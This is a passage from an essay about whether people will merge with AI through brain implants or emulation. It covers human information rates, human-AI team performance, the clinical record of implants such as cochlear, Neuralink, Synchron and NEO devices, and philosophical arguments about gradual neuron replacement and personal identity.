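The argument for merging assumes that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Zheng and Meister challenge this by estimating how much information a person processes per second, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

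Experts are no faster when they only have to look than when they also have to use their hands. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, covers his eyes and then solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds therefore took in about 11.8 bits a second (65/5.5). He then spent a similar time turning it, which suggests that his hands were not much slower than his perception.

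Zheng and Meister collect estimates of how fast people process information in many tasks, from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, and treat 10 as typical. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes connected them, so he could use a telephone instead.

The estimate doesn't count unconscious processes, such as those involved in walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that including unconscious processes could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information*, 2025). Jiang points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that the measurements come from people using natural bodies, so they can't rule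 out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Nobody has measured such a stream. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit.

Even a much faster connection would help less than it sounds. Suppose a programmer spends a tenth of her working time giving instructions to AI, and the rest deciding what she wants and judging what comes back. If a fraction p of her work goes k times faster, she finishes the whole job faster by a factor of

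1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

With p = 0.1 and k = 5, the factor is 1/0.92, so she gains about 9 per cent. An infinitely fast connection would gain her only 11 per cent. The company that He and colleagues studied was short of people to judge the work, and a faster way of issuing orders would have made that shortage worse.

Current devices that don't need surgery are far from providing even this modest gain. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets reached between 0.3 and 0.5 bits a second with the Brainfingers interface, and between about 5 and 6 with a mouse. Some implants do better, and one decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the rate of the fast typist. That would be a large gain for someone who can't speak, but a healthy office worker who used it instead of typing would fall behind her colleagues.

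### What an interface could add besides speed

Matt Angle, who runs the brain-implant company Paradromics, accepts that human behaviour conveys only tens of bits a second and that this undermines the idea of a fast mind trapped in a slow body. But in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he says people want agency and experience as well as results. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog appears. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A robot could throw the ball after the player said "left", but the player would miss the fun of throwing it.

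Angle has also explained why a slow message might still need a sophisticated device. A speed camera has to photograph a number plate in high resolution, even though the number itself takes only a few bytes to send. Similarly, a company might need thousands of electrodes to find the few bits that a person wants to convey.

These are good reasons to build implants for people who have lost their sight or movement. But they don't support the argument about keeping up with machines, because a person can enjoy throwing a basketball even if a machine throws it better. If anything, wanting to do things oneself is a reason to stop competing with machines.

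An interface might also pick up things a person hasn't deliberately expressed, such as her confusion at a graph, which would give an AI more information than her 10 bits a second. Jiang distinguishes signals a device can decode from statements a person has made. The brain may prepare several words and reject all but one, so a device that sent them all would send more information without conveying more of what she meant. Requiring her to approve each message would limit the exchange to the speed of her approval, but without that step the machine would act on its estimate of what she wants, and she would have handed over part of the decision.

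A stronger version of the merge would improve thinking itself. Zheng and Meister locate the bottleneck in the brain processing that selects what to do, not in the senses or muscles. An implant that expanded this processing would avoid their objection and would be conversion in the fullest sense. But they consider it unexplained why central thinking is so slow and handles one thing at a time, so engineers don't yet know what such an implant should change.

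Machines don't have to operate at human speed. Zheng and Meister note that engineers design roads for drivers who process about 10 bits a second. Once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild the roads for much faster machines, and people would be wise to stay off them. An enhanced human driver would then have to process information as fast as the machines to rejoin the traffic.

### Human and computer teams

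Even with a perfect connection, merging would help people keep up only if a person and a machine together did better than the machine alone. Chess once seemed to show that they would. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in working with the machines.

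Chess programs have since improved so much that a person's contribution is hard to detect. Players in top correspondence chess are still allowed to consult computers, and nearly all of their games now end in draws.

A team of a person and a machine can lose its advantage over the machine alone as the machine improves. Suppose a machine answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions in a hundred, and the machine will be right on 18 of those. If the person always defers to the machine, the team scores 90 per cent. To beat that score, she has to choose the right answer in more than 69 per cent of disagreements. If the machine improves to 99 per cent, she has to be right in more than 96 per cent of them.

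*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In general, combining them helped when the people were better than the AI on their own, probably because they could tell when to ignore it.

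The losses were mostly in tasks that required a decision. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but these made up only about a tenth of the data, and their average gain from teaming up was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A real difference would make sense, because someone writing a wedding speech has an advantage in knowing what she wants to say, while a doctor's preferences don't affect whether a diagnosis is right.

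The pooled experiments appeared before mid-2023, but later results are similar. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent. The doctors may not have known how to use GPT-4 well, so training might narrow the gap between their scores and those of GPT-4 alone.

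Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in an experiment with 776 Procter & Gamble professionals developing product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce exceptional ideas. The experiment had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show what the people added. An employer could also take the first finding as a reason to employ one person instead of two.

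Today's systems are considerably stronger than those in any of these experiments, which raises the standard a human partner has to meet on tasks with a correct answer. Human-machine teams should last longer where people supply the goal or where somebody has to take responsibility. Neither role requires an implant, because a person can state a goal or sign a document at 10 bits a second.

### Which route competition favours

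A firm that wants more thinking done can put the same program on thousands of machines within a day and replace it when a better one appears. Implants would require an operation for each worker, and a worker who resigned could take the implant to a rival. Rivalry between firms therefore strongly favours handover. Rivalry between states probably does too, since a government can build drones without having to persuade people to get implants.

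Conversion has an advantage in contests that only a person can win. Software can help a firm win a contract, but a woman who wants to win a race, pass an examination without aids or be admired for her conversation has to do it herself. Relative rank matters most in these contests, so competitors in them have the most to gain from agreeing on limits, as sports do with drugs. A winner who seems like a robot could also lose much of the prize.

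Handover could remove the reason for conversion. If the firm gives its accounts to software, Ana and Ben may have no promotion to compete for, and so no reason to get the implant.

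## Survival, medical repair and the wish to live longer

Illness gives people a stronger reason to accept an implant than convenience or rivalry does, because a separate machine can do a task for someone but can't be healthy for them. Software can do a paralysed accountant's bookkeeping, but she still can't pick up a glass of water. Surgeons already implant electrodes in the heads of paralysed people, and forecasts of a gradual transition to non-biological intelligence often start from those operations.

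In rough outline, the forecasts begin with a device that restores something a patient has lost. As surgeons get better at fitting it and manufacturers at making it, it becomes safer and cheaper. Eventually it does more than a healthy body can, and people who were never ill ask for one.

### Healing and upgrading

In *Homo Deus*, Harari claims that no clear line divides healing from upgrading. Medicine usually starts by helping people who fall below the norm, and then others use the same tools to rise above it. One of his examples is plastic surgery, which surgeons developed to rebuild the faces of soldiers wounded in the First World War and later sold to people with no injuries. Another is Viagra, which Pfizer first studied as a treatment for heart and circulation problems.

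He is right that the line between treatment and enhancement is blurred. In 2003 American regulators approved growth hormone for very short children whose bodies made a normal amount of it, and it is hard to say whether such a child is being treated or enhanced. But a blurred line doesn't make people cross it. People can stop without an exact limit, just as they turn off the hot tap even though there is no exact temperature at which a bath becomes too hot.

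Harari's examples, plastic surgery and Viagra, also differ from most implants because they can change a body that already works. Surgeons have fitted many millions of people with artificial hips and pacemakers over more than half a century, and hardly anyone with a healthy hip or heart has wanted one.

Suppose a patient functions at level h, a healthy person at level n, and anyone with the device at level d. Let r stand for the price, pain and danger of the operation, measured on the same scale. The patient gains if d − h > r, and the healthy person gains if d − n > r. Better surgery lowers r. But while d is below n, even a free, painless and safe operation would leave the healthy person worse off, so lowering r alone can't turn a repair into an enhancement.

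### Cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the hearing nerve. It is the most successful device of this kind, and the hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng estimated in 2022 that about a million people had received one. Most adult users can follow speech in a quiet room, but noisy restaurants and music are much harder. An implant has around 20 electrodes in place of some 3,500 sensory cells, and putting it in can destroy any remaining natural hearing. Someone who hears well would hear far worse with an implant.

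American regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984, for profoundly deaf adults. They have since allowed implants for babies and for people who are deaf in only one ear. As Harari would expect, the devices have spread to people with milder problems, but these people all have a hearing loss. Users can take phone calls directly through the implant and switch off their hearing to sleep, which other people can't do. Hearing people get most of that benefit from headphones and earplugs, and after four decades there is no sign that they want the surgery.

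In deep brain stimulation, a generator in the chest sends pulses to electrodes in the brain. This reduces the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease but does not stop the disease. By 2019, researchers estimated that more than 160,000 patients had received the treatment. The operation causes bleeding in the brain in about 1–2% of cases, a risk that many people with severe Parkinson's accept.

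In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a German man who had implanted electrodes to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When doctors raised the voltage, he became happier as well as calmer. He asked them to leave it a little higher than his treatment required, but they refused. He had already had the operation, so for him r was close to zero and any improvement was worth having.

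Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a man with an implant from the German company CorTec, meant to help him recover movement after a stroke. He also used its electrodes to control a computer. This was still help for a disabled person, but it suggests that adding a second function needn't require a second operation. The first enhanced people may well be former patients who accept an extra feature, rather than healthy people who volunteer for surgery.

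It is less clear what the extra feature would be. Nanthia Suthana and colleagues reported in 2012 that stimulating an area involved in memory helped seven epilepsy patients learn their way around a virtual town. This is about as close as anyone has come to the navigation implant. But when Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the same area and the neighbouring hippocampus in 49 patients in 2016, the patients' memory got worse.

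### Interfaces for movement and speech

Brain-computer interfaces for paralysed people are at a much earlier stage. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it begin a pivotal trial, the large study that comes before an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device remains experimental and that Neuralink didn't say how many people the trial would include.

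Most of the performance figures come from the company. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a healthy person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second by the company's measure, and several participants have reached that range. (The Brainfingers study used a different test and gave a lower figure for the mouse.) Some participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. A person who can't move her hands gains nearly the whole 8 to 10 bits a second, while a healthy person would undergo surgery for a rate she can already reach with a mouse.

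Participants clearly value the implant. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, has recorded more than 9,000 hours of data, about nine hours a day since his operation in January 2024. He kept using the implant even though several of its threads slipped out of his brain within weeks and he lost control of the cursor until engineers adjusted the software. Neuralink says it fixed the problem for most later participants and that the device has caused no serious harm.

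The early trials are too small to establish how safe the device is. *Precise Robotically Implanted Brain-Computer Interface*, *GB-PRIME*, *UAE-PRIME* and *VOICE*, registry entries copied by Veeva, list planned enrolments of 15, 7, 10 and 6, with no comparison groups. If 30 people have had no serious complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, because at that rate all 30 would avoid one about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). A paralysed person might accept that uncertainty, but a healthy office worker probably wouldn't.

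Synchron, another American company, implants its device without opening the skull. The device, called the Stentrode, is a mesh tube that doctors push up through the jugular vein until it rests in a blood vessel over the part of the brain that controls movement. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that in a trial of six people, placing it took a median of 20 minutes, and nobody had a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels over a year. An earlier study of four Australians, by Peter Mitchell and colleagues, also found no serious harm from the device after a year.

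In June 2026, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that Synchron was preparing for a pivotal trial that year. By November, the company had paused trials of its second-generation device because of a fault in the lead that carries signals from the implant. Synchron told Wired that it had found no safety problem and had made the decision to pause itself, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026).

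In June 2026, Paradromics placed its brain implant in its first long-term participant, a woman in her sixties whose motor neuron disease makes her speech hard to understand. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that she had used the device to speak to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. The company also reported detecting separate patterns of activity when she tried to speak and when she only imagined speaking. The result is impressive, but it comes from one patient and was reported in a press release.

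China was the first country to let a company sell an implanted brain-computer interface. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO for people aged 18 to 60 who can't grasp objects because of a spinal injury. It lets patients control an air-powered glove with their brain signals. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, citing Xinhua, reports that the trials included 36 procedures and that every participant regained some ability to grasp. *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (Arora, 2026) describes a man who could write his name again after nearly a year of rehabilitation.

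China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported in July that a patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved brain-computer interface, NEO. That month a second Chinese company, NeuroXess, said that its implant for hand movement had entered a fast-track review. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that the regulator had issued principles for classifying such devices a month earlier. NEO reportedly has a code in China's health insurance system, which could make it affordable to many more patients.

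The published figures for these programmes add up to about 80 people. The safer designs also tend to pick up less from the brain. NEO has eight sensors and sits outside the dura, the membrane around the brain. People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* quotes a hospital president who considers its main advantage to be that it never touches brain tissue. Its sensors can help a paralysed man drink from a cup, but they would do little for someone with working hands. Synchron is now developing a device that would go "beyond the blood vessels", and its chief executive has said he wants one that can reach several brain regions at once. If greater ability requires deeper surgery, d and r will rise together, and the move from repair to enhancement will be slower than past falls in price would suggest.

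### Healthy volunteers

These trials exclude healthy people, so we can learn little about demand from the fact that none have joined. The registry entry for Neuralink's first study, which Syfrah reproduces, limits participation to people with severe paralysis and lists "No" under healthy volunteers. Every human study on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page is for people who have lost movement, speech or sight.

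At least two healthy researchers have had electrodes implanted in their own bodies without a company's involvement. In 2002 Kevin Warwick, an engineer at the University of Reading, had electrodes implanted in a nerve in his arm. He used them for about three months, and in one experiment they let him sense the distance of objects through ultrasound. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy travelled to Belize and paid a surgeon to put electrodes in his brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed the electronics. Both men wanted to do research, so they are poor examples of the ordinary desires that the transition is supposed to depend on.

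The companies do expect customers other than patients. Paradromics says its technology is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and it plans to use the same platform for direct interaction with AI. Neuralink's plan to implant healthy people depends on its devices first showing a consistent safety record, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors. Investors valued Neuralink at up to $42 billion in private share sales in summer 2026, which may reflect hopes of a market beyond paralysed people. American doctors can legally use an approved device for purposes the FDA hasn't reviewed, so approval for ALS could bring the first real test of whether healthy people want an implant.

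### Whole brain emulation

A person with an implant still has a brain that will die. People who want to outlive their brains usually hope to do so through whole brain emulation or by replacing the brain piece by piece.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the best survey of emulation, defines a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation as one that does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary would be a simulation. If her daughter asked it about a childhood holiday missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the holiday or say that it couldn't.

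To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its wiring and then run a model that fits both. The mapping kills the animal if it isn't already dead. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Someone who wanted to survive this way would have to give up her brain without knowing whether the later steps would work or whether the result would be her.

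Researchers have complete wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Mouse maps are still partial. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, around a five-hundredth of the brain, together with recordings of activity from the same animal.

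Mapping a brain's wiring has become much cheaper. The original worm map cost an estimated 16,500 dollars per neuron, and recent work on young zebrafish costs roughly 100. At that price, mapping a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost 8.6 trillion dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about a dollar per neuron by 2030, which would lower the cost of a human brain map to 86 billion. But mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's, and take people longer to check. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and checking it another 7 to 21 billion.

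The larger gap is in data on brain activity, since nobody has recorded every neuron firing in any animal's whole brain, not even the worm's. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly they connect or which chemicals they respond to, and researchers can't yet infer these properties from the map alone. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Computing power is less of an obstacle, because large clusters have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons.

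In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for banana, with its brain activity shown alongside. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the company's chief executive then wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) repeated the claim but noted that Eon hadn't published the work. Carboncopies rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, although the group wants brain emulation to succeed.

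Two weeks later, researchers used a network based on a worm's wiring to drive the same kind of virtual fly body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If that network can make a virtual fly walk, walking is weak evidence that a model has reproduced a fly's brain. A better test would be to disturb particular neurons and check whether the model and the living animal respond the same way.

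Brain emulation has disappointed people before. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 notes that the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, missed several of its goals. It also mentions the common complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm, decades after researchers mapped the worm's wiring. Progress may have been slow partly because so few people work on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 do so directly. The report's summary suggests that emulations of insect-sized brains could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human brain simulation as "a few decades away".

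### The incentive argument and de Grey's reply

Fight Aging!'s 2013 post *The Incentives Associated With Becoming a Machine Entity* argues that if the engineering succeeds, most people would give up their biological bodies and brains. People buy affordable tools that improve their lives, raise their output and give them new options, and the most productive groups become the cultural mainstream. Machine bodies and brains would offer longer life and greater ability, so the majority would eventually move into them and trade with "Amish-like groups" who remained biological.

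The argument relies on economic selection as well as motive. Even if many people wanted to stay biological, the groups that switched would out-earn them. The economic part is weaker than it was in 2013, because a biological society can now hope to raise its output with separate AI systems.

A 2018 Fight Aging! post described the transition to non-biological intelligence as a series of sensible choices, including replacing neurons one at a time with tiny machines. It predicted that few people would turn down longer lives, perfect memory, freedom from disease or several streams of consciousness at once. Nobody has yet replaced a neuron in a living human brain with an artificial one.

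In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults said they wouldn't want medical treatments that would let them live to 120 or beyond, though about two-thirds of those surveyed thought most other people would. Respondents may have imagined decades of frailty. When a survey published in 2016 by Yael Donner, Kristen Fortney and colleagues promised lasting good health, most people wanted to reach 120.

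Robert Ettinger's 1960s book on cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, appeared in 11 languages and got him onto Johnny Carson's television show, but it produced hardly any volunteers (Farman, 2022, *Transhumanism*). Most people presumably doubt that cryonics works, so their refusal doesn't show that they would refuse a method that worked.

According to the 2013 post, Aubrey de Grey replies that people want to leave their bodies mainly because bodies age and fall ill. If medicine cured ageing, being "made of meat" would have fewer drawbacks, and people would have less desire to be made of anything else. The post partly agrees. It predicts that rejuvenation will arrive long before neurons can be safely replaced, and suggests that comfortable, healthy people might put less effort into developing the replacements.

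### Fleeing a harm and seeking a gain

The disagreement is about which motive drives the transition, the wish to escape harm or the wish for more than a healthy human life offers. Medicine could provide a longer life and freedom from disease without changing what a person is made of, but a cure for ageing wouldn't provide perfect memory or several streams of consciousness.

A person converts if the harm she escapes plus the gain she expects outweighs the danger, expense and strangeness of converting. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate how the order in which technologies arrive can determine whether she converts.

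| Situation when conversion becomes available | Harm escaped | Gain | Cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing has no cure | 8 | 3 | 6 | Converts (11 > 6) |
| Medicine has already cured ageing | 1 | 3 | 6 | Stays (4 < 6) |
| Ageing cured, and conversion offers far more | 1 | 7 | 6 | Converts (8 > 6) |
| Ageing cured, and conversion has become safe and cheap | 1 | 3 | 2 | Converts (4 > 2) |

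If conversion to a non-biological form becomes possible before a cure for ageing, people will convert to avoid dying, and a later cure won't reverse this because their biological bodies will be gone. If the cure comes first, the same people will remain biological. De Grey's reply then holds for as long as the benefits of converting are smaller than the drawbacks, which could be a few years or forever. His reply therefore gives a reason to expect delay, and the incentive argument depends on showing that healthy people would eventually want those benefits for their own sake.

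People cured of ageing could still die in accidents. A young adult in a rich country has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in a given year, and someone who kept that risk indefinitely would live another 2,000 years on average. An operation with a 1 per cent chance of killing her would reduce her life expectancy by 20 years, compared with about a month for an 80-year-old who expects to live eight more years. But a machine body that halved her yearly risk would add 2,000 years, so she should still accept the operation if she cared only about life expectancy. However, as Fight Aging! remarks, hardly anyone goes through life expecting a fatal accident.

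Neither age reversal nor human brain emulation exists yet. Nobody has shown that a treatment reverses human ageing as a whole, and researchers still disagree about whether they have emulated a fly. AI might speed up the development of both, in which case the handover to AI would affect whether people ever wanted to convert to a non-biological form.

### How far repair could go

The clinical record supports a phase of repair but offers almost no support for a phase of enhancement. About a million people have accepted cochlear implants and more than a hundred thousand have accepted electrodes deep in their brains, while newer interfaces give paralysed people something they badly want. Apart from a patient who asked for a higher voltage and a few researchers who experimented on themselves, there is little sign of people seeking to go beyond the normal range, and no interface yet gives a healthy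 person much that a phone or a mouse couldn't.

Conversion might not depend on healthy people choosing it, though, because everyone who lives long enough falls ill. If doctors could renew hearts and joints before they could renew brains, many people would reach 110 with sound bodies and failing memories, and a device that restored memory would be an ordinary repair. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that a prototype improved memory by about a third in a small group of epilepsy patients. It stimulated the hippocampus with patterns modelled on each patient's own neural activity. If such devices worked in dementia, a patient who only wanted to stay as capable as she had been at 60 might accept one part after another as the disease advanced, until machinery did most of her thinking. De Grey's reply would then fail, unless the cure for ageing reached the brain in time.

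## Whether small steps preserve the person and add up to consent

If surgeons replaced a dementia patient's brain part by part, her family might wonder whether she was still there, and whether she had agreed to become what she now was. A reassuring answer to the first question is that each operation left her the same person, so the whole series did too. By the same reasoning, she agreed to the result because she agreed to each operation.

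Arguments of this form face the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The paradox arises from vague words such as "heap", for which a tiny difference never seems to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out the main diagnoses. Some philosophers think there is a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one of the steps is false. Others think that in borderline cases "this is a heap" is neither true nor false, or is true only to a degree, so that small losses of truth can add up.

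The length of a chain of steps is not in itself an objection, though. If every runner in a relay passes the baton to the next, the last runner will have it however many runners there are. Whether the person and their consent last through a gradual transition depends on whether each step preserves both in full or loses a little of them.

### A brain replaced piece by piece

In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon opening the skull of a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the living layer and the program and check whether he feels any difference. Once he is satisfied, the surgeon leaves the program connected, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the patient's mind is running on a computer, and he hasn't even lost his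 train of thought. The surgeon withdraws its hand, the old body dies, and he wakes up in a new one.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a finer-grained method called nanotransfer. Tiny devices enter the brain, and each attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it. Nobody can do this with even one neuron in a living person, but the argument requires only that it be possible.

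Chalmers argues from a case in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, no living brain is left.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If that is true of every month, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.

Conclusion: Dave survives.

The second premise is hard to deny because identity is transitive: if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that one particular operation killed Dave. Chalmers replies that the surgeons could work in smaller steps, down to single neurons, and it is hard to believe that losing one neuron kills anyone, since people lose neurons all the time.

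The remaining possibility, suggested by the sorites paradox, is that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave survives each month almost completely but is gradually dying throughout. Chalmers accepts that this position is available but finds it counterintuitive, and asks whether the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would then be gradually killing us too. A person who thinks that survival requires living tissue can fairly reply that ordinary turnover replaces living matter with more living matter, whereas Dave's surgeons remove it.

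Chalmers is more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement than that they would survive having their brain scanned and a copy run. If the scan left Dave's brain intact, there would be two Daves, and most people would say that the biological one was Dave and the digital one was a copy. It is hard to see how destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave. Gradual replacement never produces a second Dave. Chalmers therefore considers it the safest form of uploading, and is "reasonably confident" that people would survive it.

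However, whether there is a second Dave depends on what the surgeons do with the tissue they remove. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes raised this problem in the seventeenth century about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. If somebody reassembles the old planks, two ships have a claim to be the original. Surgeons who could keep Dave's tissue alive could likewise reassemble his brain at the end of the 100 months, and the man who woke up would presumably believe he was Dave.

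### Whether experience would fade

If the finished machine had no experiences, it would hardly matter to Dave that it answered to his name. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) opposes the gradual replacement argument, which it presents as a simple induction: replacing one neuron changes nothing, so replacing them all changes nothing. In that form, it is as weak as the argument that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed, because removing one grain makes no difference.

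*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives a better version. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person's brain has no experiences. If the person's neurons were replaced with silicon one at a time, experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end the person's whole experience of watching a basketball game, which would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature.

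If experience faded, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Dave sees bright red uniforms and hears a roaring crowd, while Joe sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. But Joe's brain does everything Dave's does, so he says that the uniforms are bright red, and as far as anyone can tell he believes it. He is rational and paying attention, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers considers this so unlikely that he concludes experience wouldn't fade, and the duplicate would be conscious after all. He denies that this is a sorites argument. He allows that consciousness might come in degrees, and rejects Joe because a healthy mind isn't so badly mistaken about itself.

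John Searle described a worse possibility in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As silicon chips replace more of your brain, your conscious experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to shout that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice reply, "I see a red object in front of me."

Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in the brain for the horror to occur. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do in someone who could see, so they can't also be producing the thought "I am going blind". This is a good answer to Searle's scene, but it doesn't rule out a version in which experience disappears and no conscious subject remains to object.

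Joe may not be as healthy as Chalmers assumes, either. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is clearly failing, and that calling him healthy merely because his brain is organised like Dave's begs the question. There are also real people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection could miss a real change in experience.

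The most careful recent reply, Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), compares Joe with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers swap tiny pieces of the bronze for gold. For a while it is unclear whether the statue counts as a bronze, and eventually it clearly doesn't, but it never becomes a faint bronze or a bronze of somebody else. If consciousness is a pattern of activity in brain tissue, Joe may be in a similar position, with no fact about whether he has Dave's vivid experience or none. In that case he isn't seeing pink, and he isn't a conscious person who is badly wrong about his own mind.

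This reply depends on two contestable assumptions, both of which Mogensen accepts. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, an idea many philosophers find unintelligible. The second is that conscious activity belongs to the brain as a whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the parts that handle vision, leaving a person who was definitely conscious, definitely without visual experience and unaware of the loss, and Chalmers's argument would work again. Mogensen shows that someone who believes silicon can't be conscious can give a coherent account of the cases in between, so gradual replacement doesn't prove that it can. He doesn't himself claim that silicon can't be conscious.

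Moravec's button could usefully reveal a faulty program, but it couldn't reveal a lost experience, so it doesn't settle the matter. Chalmers imagines almost the same device, a switch between a patch of brain and its silicon copy, and remarks that nobody needs to run the experiment because we already know the person would report that nothing had changed. He thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But like the patient Klatzmann and Doerig imagined, the person would say so whether or not her experience had changed.

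Chalmers expects that once people had friends with partly silicon brains who behaved normally, they would come to find it faintly ridiculous to believe that those friends had stopped being conscious. He is probably right, but people's growing confidence would not be further evidence that conversion was safe.

### Whether the survivor would be the same person

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that merging with AI could end the person who hoped to benefit from it, even if the resulting being was conscious. Many transhumanists believe that a person is a pattern of information, which could run on neurons or chips. But an enhancement changes the pattern, so anyone who holds this view has to say which changes a person survives. Schneider thinks nobody has drawn that line convincingly. A person clearly survives forgetting a telephone number, but may not survive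 having their memory, temperament and way of reasoning replaced within a year.

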